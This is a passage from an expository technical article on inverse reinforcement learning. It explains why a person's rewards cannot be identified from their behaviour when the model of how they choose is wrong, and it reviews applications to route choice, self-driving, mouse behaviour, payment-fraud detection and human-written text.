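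The upper bound also holds when no weights explain the behaviour exactly. The estimate then converges just as fast to the weights that best reproduce the person's behaviour under soft optimality, which may differ from what the person cares about.

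## What if people do not choose the way the model assumes?

Soft optimality is an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. People also procrastinate, misjudge odds and plan only a few steps ahead, and these errors are systematic rather than random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A model that treats every mistake as noise cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

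Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both people's reward and their way of choosing, so inferring the two together from behaviour does not solve the problem.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *planner* for the way a person chooses. A planner is a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ explains an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward can explain any policy $\pi$ when paired with a suitable planner, such as the one that returns $\pi$ for every reward.

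Three pairs are especially easy to construct. Let $R_\pi$ be the reward that gives 1 for the action the person takes in each state and 0 for any other action.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | $R_\pi$ |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-R_\pi$ |
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and returns $\pi$ | 0 everywhere |

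Applied to a driver, all three pairs predict every trip correctly. The first means that the driver loves every turn they take, the second means that they hate every turn and always choose the worst one, and the third means that they want nothing.

Watching the driver in more cities helped with the ambiguity that remains under a correct behavioural model, but it doesn't help here, because someone who minimises $-R$ makes the same choices as someone who maximises $R$, whatever the roads look like. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that the possible harm is also large. If the reward could be anything, then for any policy an assistant follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

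### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, a common rule is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.
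2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table.
3. Those pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest possible explanation.

The same reasoning applies to the explanation the researcher hopes to find. One more short instruction can reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner minimise instead of maximise. A simplicity rule therefore gives almost the same score to the intended reward and its opposite.

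The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. The proofs therefore cover only languages in which basic operations, such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the rule still fails when it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

They also argue, without proving it, that a reasonable explanation is more complex than the three in the table, because it has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, people would pay different amounts for goods depending on digits from their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To work out how much people want chocolate, one has to know how much of the price came from the digits. The tie between a reward and its opposite is enough to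 defeat the rule even without this part of the argument.

### Adding assumptions

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. Soft optimality is a strong normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker ones will be enough to infer rewards from behaviour.

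One possibility is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weak. Or she may want Bob to win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is strong. The two rewards are opposites, yet they lead to the same action. Someone who could see whether Alice's decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which reward she had. With a real person, this requires knowing what the processes in their brain represent.

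Shah and colleagues tested two other assumptions, both of which require people to plan the same way across similar tasks. They represented the planner as a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of value iteration. In one version, the researcher knows the reward in some tasks. The network learns the planner from 7,000 such tasks, and backpropagation then finds the rewards that would produce the observed behaviour in 1,000 others. The other version assumes people are close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

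The tests used 14-by-14 grids and twelve simulated demonstrators. One was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring the true reward earned as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows the average score for each group of six.

| How the method models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
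|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes noisily optimal behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, starts near optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learns with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues' results for learning the biases are better than their conclusion suggests. They conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. This is true for demonstrators without noise, but with noise, the exact planner did much worse than either learned planner.

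The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. Without a starting assumption, the network learned nearly useless rewards even though it was the best predictor of behaviour. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, while the two successful learning methods predicted 62% and 64%.

### How much error can the model contain?

Skalse and Abate study a researcher who keeps a fixed behavioural model that is wrong. Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the true one, each of which turns a reward into a policy. The main condition for $f$ to tolerate the error is

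$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_1 \text{ and } R_2 \text{ rank all policies in the same order}.$$

Here $R_2$ is the true reward and $R_1$ is the one the researcher infers. The assumed model must also be able to explain every policy the true model can produce.

For soft optimality, they prove that the only error that satisfies these conditions is a wrong value of the randomness parameter $\lambda$. If people are noisier than the researcher thinks, the inferred reward is scaled down by a constant factor, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Any other error can change the order for at least some rewards.

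A wrong discount factor is one such error. Suppose someone can have a snack worth 4 now or a meal worth an unknown amount $y$ one step later, and chooses the meal 27% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the log-odds of choosing the meal are −1, so $\gamma y - 4 = -1$ and $y = 3/\gamma$. The last column shows what an assistant with a discount factor of 0.9 would choose for this person.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred value of the meal | Assistant's choice |
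|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | Meal |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | Meal |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | Snack |

If the person's discount factor is 0.5, the meal is worth 6 to them. A researcher who assumes 0.9 mistakes impatience for a lack of interest in the meal, and concludes that the person would choose the snack even if both were available at once. Assuming 0.6 is a smaller error and does no harm here.

Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discount factors, however close, some reward leads to a wrong optimal policy, provided that the choice of action affects the next state somewhere. This happens because potential shaping that doesn't change behaviour at a discount factor $\gamma_1$ leaves an extra term $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$ at $\gamma_2$, and the potential $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large. They prove a similar result for wrong dynamics, using rewards that differ between an action's possible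 outcomes, as in the example of the commuter's ferry.

Skalse and Abate show that a model whose predicted policies are always close to the real ones is safe only if very different rewards produce clearly different policies. No model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward meets this condition under their measure of distance between rewards. For example, a faint liking for left turns and a faint dislike of them are as far apart as possible on that measure but produce almost the same behaviour, so a slight error in the model can cause one to be mistaken for the other.

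### Experiments with simulated biases

These theorems concern the worst case. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations, where they knew the true reward, to measure how much damage a wrong model does. They created biased demonstrators by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, they lowered the discount factor to make a demonstrator short-sighted, and gave more weight to good outcomes to make one optimistic. They then calculated the exact probability of each candidate reward given the demonstrator's trajectories.

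In random environments with ten states, treating a biased demonstrator as merely noisy made the inferred rewards much less accurate, and could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities over rewards. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than assuming noise. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a plan that stops after a few steps, worked better than assuming noise.

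Skalse and Abate's results seem less favourable to approximate models of behaviour. But the learner in these environments considered only 64 candidate rewards, all zero outside three states, which excluded most of the shaped rewards that produce the worst cases. A large neural network can represent nearly all of those shaped rewards.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased demonstrator can reveal more than a rational one if the learner models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge into traffic. Its driver had one of four possible rewards, so the information gained can be at most $\ln 4 = 1.386$. The last column comes from a second method, which returns a single estimate of the reward. A value of 1 means the estimate points in exactly the right direction.

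| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained about the reward | Similarity of learned and true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the other cars under all four rewards, so the trajectories revealed almost nothing about the reward. With a shorter horizon, a driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake. In the random environments, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses revealed more than rational behaviour did for at least one strength of the bias. This advantage depends on an accurate model of the bias, which researchers rarely have for real people.

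### Hyperbolic discounting

Many studies of people and animals support *hyperbolic discounting* over exponential discounting by $\gamma^t$. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$. This weight falls quickly at first and slowly later, so preferences can reverse as time passes. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow.

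Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of joining a gym under hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. Going home is worth 0 and ends the episode. Before joining, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so it is better than going home. After joining, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

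A researcher therefore has to make an assumption about how people deal with their changing preferences. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, so they join and exercise. A *naive* person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that they would go home, so they never join. If a researcher sees the naive person's behaviour and assumes that they discount exponentially and choose optimally, the researcher must conclude that, for this person, paying for a membership and then going home is at least as good as going straight home.

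Knowing the discount function doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of someone who discounts non-exponentially doesn't determine the reward well enough to identify the optimal policy. In the gym example, for instance, the two rewards make a resolute person behave in exactly the same way.

| Joining | Exercising | Later effects | Whole plan, before joining | Exercising, if the membership is a gift |
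|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 12 | −12 | 1 | 6 |

A person who starts with a free membership goes home under the first reward and exercises under the second. This can't happen with exponential discounting and a known $\gamma$, because the rewards for exercising and for its later effects count in the same proportion no matter when the person starts.

### Mistaken beliefs

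People choose based on what they expect to happen, which may differ from what will happen. Rawat and Rust describe both economics and inverse reinforcement learning as inferring the preferences of people who maximise expected reward given their beliefs about the consequences of their actions. The transition probabilities in the Bellman equation represent those beliefs. Researchers usually set these probabilities to the true dynamics, which assumes that people's beliefs are correct.

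In the example of the snack and the meal, suppose the person believes that the meal will arrive with probability $q$. We can then infer from their choices only that $\gamma q y = 3$. The meal may be worth 6 to them if they are either impatient ($\gamma = 0.5$, $q = 1$) or doubtful that it will come ($\gamma = 1$, $q = 0.5$). It may also be worth only 3, if they are patient and certain that it will come ($\gamma = q = 1$). Observing the same choice many more times would not show which explanation is correct.

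More generally, let $B(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probabilities that the person believes and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ the true ones. If $V$ is the person's value function, a researcher who uses $T$ can explain the behaviour perfectly with the reward

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[B(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a)\big]\,V(s').$$

The second term turns a false belief into a like or dislike for the action. If a driver wrongly thinks a bridge is usually jammed, $\hat r$ includes a distaste for the bridge. Once the driver hears the bridge is clear, they start to use it, but $\hat r$ still predicts they will avoid it. A researcher could test for this by asking drivers what they expect, or by giving them accurate traffic information and watching whether their routes change.

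People may also be unaware of some of their options, or have fewer than the researcher thinks. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that a mistake about the available options can be catastrophic for reward inference in some cases.

### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. Someone who has just subscribed to a film service may watch several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best, so their early choices are a poor guide to their tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences from their choices, under two models of learning.

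The weaker model assumes only that the person has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that the average reward they lose per step, compared with always acting as well as possible, shrinks to zero. An observer can then learn which action is best simply by predicting that it is whatever the person did last time. The observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the limit on the person's total loss. But the observer cannot learn how much better the best action is. For example, a viewer who likes thrillers best and watches nothing else has no regret, whether they find comedies nearly as good or terrible.

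In the stronger model, the person chooses in a softly optimal way based on estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. An observer who knows how noisy the choices are and the sum of the rewards can then recover each reward from how often the person takes each action. Suppose a viewer picks thrillers over comedies half the time for the first 50 films and 80% of the time after that. With $\lambda = 1$, the true difference in reward is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The difference estimated from the overall frequencies is about 0.62 after 100 films and about 1.30 after 1,000, because the first 50 films make up a shrinking share of the total.

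When actions also affect later states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the action values. Separating these values into immediate and later rewards is still as hard as it is when the person being observed has finished learning.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Some people never become good at a task, and a researcher may have records from many of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* handles this without assuming a particular pattern of mistakes. The researcher declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much reward demonstrator $k$ loses compared with the best policy, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy

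$$J^*(r) - J^{\pi_k}(r) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The left-hand side is Lazzati and colleagues' compatibility score, calculated for each demonstrator. This score depends on the scale of the reward, so the rewards for all state-action pairs must be non-negative and add up to 1.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. The paper proves that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator has a low enough limit and spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody else visited. If earlier demonstrators covered 20 pairs and the new one spends 40% of the time on other pairs, a limit below $0.4/20 = 0.02$ is enough. With suitable coverage, the truly best policy can be optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward, even if no demonstrator comes close to following it.

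The paper compares this with two methods that combine all the demonstrations in a single objective: a maximum-entropy method with a separate noise level for each demonstrator, and a method that learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. For each method, it constructs data sets in which the learned reward rates the best policy substantially below another, while the combined limits determine the right rewards almost exactly. Maximum likelihood tends to give higher rewards to whatever people do often, so a common mistake can look like a preference.

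The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the researcher has to say how much reward each person loses before knowing what the reward is. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and a limit of 1 excludes no rewards.

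## What have these methods recovered from real human trajectories?

Nobody can observe a real person's true reward, so studies of human behaviour rely on indirect evidence. The simplest kind is fit, which is how probable the recorded behaviour is under the learned reward. Poor fit is evidence against a reward, but rewards that predict the same behaviour fit equally well.

Most studies also test predictions on records left out of training, which detects a model that has only memorised its data. But if those records come from the same environment, the ambiguity remains. A researcher who sets aside a fifth of the mouse's lever presses will find that the four rewards considered earlier predict them equally well. Experts can inspect a learned reward and reject it if it is absurd, but "this mouse likes lever 1" and "this mouse likes chamber 1" both sound reasonable. A learned reward can also be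 useful, for example by helping a car drive well, though other parts of the car's software may explain the good driving.

Tran and colleagues apply a similar standard in their 2026 review of how people choose routes and daily activities. They accept held-out trips as evidence of how well a method predicts the behaviour of the same people on the same roads, and tests in a new setting as evidence of how well it transfers. To judge whether a method has recovered the right reward, they require either an actual intervention, such as a new toll, or data generated from known preferences.

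Artificial demonstrators have known preferences, but a comparison of human and artificial demonstrations by Orsini and colleagues suggests that results from artificial demonstrators may not apply to people. One likely reason is that an artificial demonstrator usually acts on the same state that the algorithm receives, whereas people also act on memories, habits and things that no sensor recorded. The comparison concerned imitation, which is easier than recovering the reward.

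### Routes in Google Maps

The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust, is by Barnes and colleagues, in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million others, all from the same two weeks. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments. The features of each segment included its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type.

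"Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps" splits the world into regions and trains a separate reward model for each. It assumes that drivers make their next few choices probabilistically, favouring better routes, and then follow the single best route. Applying the probabilistic model to the next 10 choices gave the most accurate routes and took less time to train than applying it to the whole route.

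The table shows how often the highest-reward route exactly matched the traveller's route in nine test cities. The first two rows are rules written by hand. The learned models all started from the second rule and adjusted it.

| Reward | Learned numbers worldwide | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | none | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | none | 42.7% | 44.8% |
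| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate number for each connection between segments | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus separate numbers | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Worldwide, the last model matched 49.6% of car trips, while the older rule, based on travel time and penalties, matched 42.8%. Barnes and colleagues report this as a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% gain for two-wheelers comes only from the test cities, because worldwide data were not available.

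Most of the improvement came from the separate numbers, which added almost four percentage points, while the neural network added less than one to the weighted sum. But the separate numbers describe particular places. A newly built road has no such number, so for that road the model has to rely on the features.

The model with only separate numbers fit the recorded trips worse than the weighted sum did, giving them a far lower likelihood, but it predicted more of them exactly. An exact match depends only on which route has the highest reward, while the likelihood also depends on how much higher that reward is than the others. A reward can therefore rank routes well even if the differences it assigns between them are badly wrong in size.

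Some of the learned numbers clearly don't measure preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed and drivers used the road anyway. The model learned a large positive adjustment that cancelled the map's penalty. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch of road as drivable when plastic posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative adjustment even though drivers had no choice but to avoid it. Tran and colleagues make the general point that a prohibition is different from a strong dislike.

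The distinction hardly matters for finding routes today, but it would if someone corrected the map. The Nottingham penalty would disappear but the learned adjustment would remain, so the model would favour that road too strongly until it was retrained.

The trips are also imperfect evidence of what drivers want, because Google recorded them while people were using its navigation and many drivers may just have followed the app's suggestion. Tran and colleagues warn that routes a platform selects do not necessarily reveal the population's preferences. Barnes and colleagues expect their model to learn "some rewards which do not reflect users' true latent preferences", even after carefully cleaning the data.

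They did test the rewards under one kind of change, by using models trained in one region to predict routes in another. Accuracy fell, which they interpret as evidence of local preferences. Drivers in Cairo and Cologne may well have different preferences, but differences in map quality, traffic or the accuracy of the predicted travel times could also explain the drop.

They also compared several behavioural models. With the most flexible reward, their own model matched 50.3% of car trips, full soft optimality matched 50.1%, and a model in which drivers expect to choose perfectly after the current turn matched 49.9%. These scores are so close that they give little reason to prefer one model, or the reward it learned, over another. The paper compares the models' predictions but not their learned rewards.

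### Other records of travel

Tran and colleagues found few studies that went beyond prediction. In one of the stronger ones, Zhao and Liang (2023) learned a neural reward from the GPS records of Shanghai taxis and predicted routes to destinations left out of training. This is a real test because a policy trained for the old destinations can't be applied directly to new ones. However, the roads and drivers stayed the same, so the test does not show that the reward would hold in another city or after prices changed.

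Other researchers have tried to explain whole days instead of single trips. The state includes the time, the person's location and what they still have to do, and the actions include starting or ending an activity. Song and colleagues (2024) learned rewards from mobile phone signals and tested them in more than one setting, but phone signals give only a rough idea of what people were doing. Liang and colleagues (2026) used travel surveys from Singapore and converted the learned policy into readable rules. Tran and colleagues point out that such rules may describe the learned policy faithfully without describing what people want.

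In their own example, a parent drives a child to school, continues to work, and appears to detour around a toll road. The parent may want to save money, avoid congestion, or get the child to school on time. Perhaps they didn't know about the faster road or had no access to a suitable vehicle. There may have been no detour, because a gap in the GPS record can look like one. A flexible reward can fit the record in all of these cases by making the toll road less attractive.

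Removing the toll would help distinguish between some of these explanations. A parent who was saving money would probably return to the road, while one who didn't know about the road would not. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is still little evidence about responses to actual interventions, and little evidence that learned rewards transfer between road networks.

### Driving in Las Vegas

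A reward for driving itself has to account for decisions about speed and distance made several times a second. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used about 556 hours of skilled human driving in Las Vegas, divided into 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds. They left out lane changes, so the car mainly had to learn to follow traffic. Their system, DriveIRL, plans in three steps.

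1. A hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. An optional safety filter removes those that could end in a collision if the vehicle ahead braked hard.
3. A neural network with about 88,700 weights scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

Training raises the probability of the proposed trajectory closest to what the human driver did. The probabilities follow the maximum-entropy formula, but the sum $Z$ covers only the proposed trajectories, so the computer can calculate it exactly. With this simplification, the network learns a score for several seconds of driving, including the car's final position, which resembles an action value more than a reward for a single moment.

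On 3,000 simulated test scenes, DriveIRL without the filter stayed closer to the human driver's path than a standard car-following formula, with an average error of 2.35 compared with 4.48. It collided in fewer scenes (0.3% against 0.5%), but its ride was less comfortable. In a test on the Las Vegas Strip, also without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour.

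Phan-Minh and colleagues also removed one feature at a time, which provides a limited check against alternative rewards. Without the feature for jerk, or sudden changes in acceleration, the model followed the human path slightly more closely than the full model did, with an error of 2.20 instead of 2.29. But its safety score fell from 0.925 to 0.863, so choosing between the two models by similarity to the human driver would have favoured the less safe one.

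Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, kept the design of the scoring network but trained it on 1,360 hours of driving and replaced the program that proposes trajectories. The new program searches possible sequences of acceleration and braking using a reward they wrote by hand, which penalises collisions, discomfort and driving too slowly, among other things. The learned network then chooses the most human-like of the 100 trajectories that the search returns.

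They tested four planners on public roads in Las Vegas. "Search alone" follows the search's first choice and has no learned scores.

| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per uncomfortable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 115.8 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 87.9 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.9 | 2.4 |

TreeIRL improved on DriveIRL about 12-fold in safety takeovers overall. Tomov and colleagues describe it as about two orders of magnitude safer, which fits one type of failure. With DriveIRL, the safety driver had to intervene every 2.6 miles to keep the car from hitting a vehicle it was following, but this never happened with TreeIRL.

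DriveIRL and TreeIRL use learned scoring networks of the same design, so most of this difference probably comes from the trajectories the network could choose from. The effect of the learned scores is clearer in the comparison between TreeIRL and search alone, where adding them more than doubled the distance between takeovers and made the ride more comfortable. Both takeover figures are based on only about 15 events, and the safety drivers sometimes took over when a later simulation showed that no collision would have followed.

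The differences were much smaller in simulation. Across 7,051 simulated scenarios, TreeIRL, search alone and both versions of DriveIRL all had collision rates that rounded to 1%. This is a reason for caution about methods that researchers have tested only in simulators. These results do not show whether the learned scores describe what drivers care about, and neither team tested its scores in a different city or against other scores that fitted the human driving equally well.

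### Mice in a labyrinth

Engineers use a learned reward to improve a route or a ride, while behavioural scientists use it to explain behaviour. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to mice exploring a labyrinth. They model the reward as a weighted combination of a few maps, each of which assigns a value to every location in the labyrinth. The weights change over time, so the model can represent a mouse becoming less interested in water after drinking and more interested in exploring.

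Their data cover two groups of mice, one short of water and one not. This helps in interpreting the maps, since visiting the water spout should be more rewarding to thirsty mice. But both groups explored the same maze, so comparing them cannot test how well the rewards predict behaviour when the maze changes.

The shape of a labyrinth can also make rewards ambiguous. In a maze that only branches, every move takes the mouse between an even-numbered level and an odd-numbered one. Unless the model also lets the mouse stay where it is, the rewards of even and odd levels are as ambiguous as those of the commuter who alternates between home and elsewhere. Letting the reward vary over time adds more ambiguity, which a researcher has to limit by assuming that the reward changes slowly.

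### Payment fraud

People who commit payment fraud adapt to the system meant to stop them, so their trajectories contain information about strategy. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied records from the payment company Ant International covering 1.29 million users and 26.28 million payments. An action is the next payment attempt, including the card, device, amount and waiting time. The state is the history of attempts and their outcomes.

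Their method, PaySeqGen, alternates between training a linear reward and training a neural policy. Some of the reward's features combine an action with the previous outcome, such as switching cards on the same device after the system rejects a payment. A model of the company's system supplies the outcomes, because the real system cannot process invented payments. The trained policy then generates artificial fraud, which the researchers add to the training data of fraud detectors.

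This improved two detectors in a 30-day test on live traffic. One found 43.9% of fraudulent payments among the 2% that it rated riskiest, up from 40.7%, and the other improved from 41.8% to 44.6%. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented losses of $9,738. A simpler type of detector gained almost nothing in offline tests.

The methods again ranked differently on realism and usefulness. On four of five measures, sequences from behavioural cloning resembled real fraud more closely than PaySeqGen's did. But adding the cloned sequences made the company's main detector slightly worse, while adding PaySeqGen's improved it.

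He and colleagues also used the reward to explain a strategy. In one fraudulent sequence, the reward was high for a run of rapid retries with different cards, first at one fixed amount and then at a lower one. They turned this pattern into a rule, searched for it in other records, and found it in 35 of 885 fraudulent sequences (3.95%) and 4 of 1,604 legitimate ones (0.25%). The ratio changed little when they required a larger or smaller drop in the amount.

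The search confirms that the pattern is associated with fraud, but not that fraudsters value it for its own sake. Someone who cares only about successful payments would do the same if they expected a smaller amount on another card to get through. The two explanations lead to different predictions if the company changes its rules so that smaller payments no longer pass more easily. Fraudsters who want only successful payments should then stop lowering the amount, while those who value the retries themselves should continue.

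He and colleagues did not run this test or compare their reward with others that fit equally well. When they removed the features that combine actions with outcomes, the artificial fraud became less useful for training most detectors. This shows that responses to earlier outcomes matter for imitating fraud, but both explanations would predict that.

### Human writing as a trajectory

A written text can also be a trajectory. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The dynamics are deterministic because each action adds its token to the end of the text. Training a language model to predict the next token is therefore behavioural cloning on human demonstrations.

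If writers were softly optimal, with a known $\lambda$ and no discounting, we could infer from their writing which of two complete answers to the same prompt has the higher total reward, and by how much, but not how that reward is divided among the tokens. For example, adding 5 to the reward for beginning an answer with "Sorry" and subtracting 5 from the reward for whatever token comes next changes no answer's total, so the original and altered rewards predict the same writing.

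This ambiguity is mostly harmless for training a language model, because adding a token always has the same effect. The behavioural model is a bigger problem, because people write jokes, lies and careless mistakes. A reward learned by assuming that all of this is softly optimal will favour typical text over good text. The 2025 work on learning reasoning rewards from expert demonstrations uses more carefully chosen examples, but it still requires the assumption that the expert's text is better than the alternatives.

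Developers often ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. These comparisons determine the answers' rewards only up to an unknown constant for each prompt. They can show that one medical explanation is better than another, but not whether a good medical explanation is worth more than a good joke.
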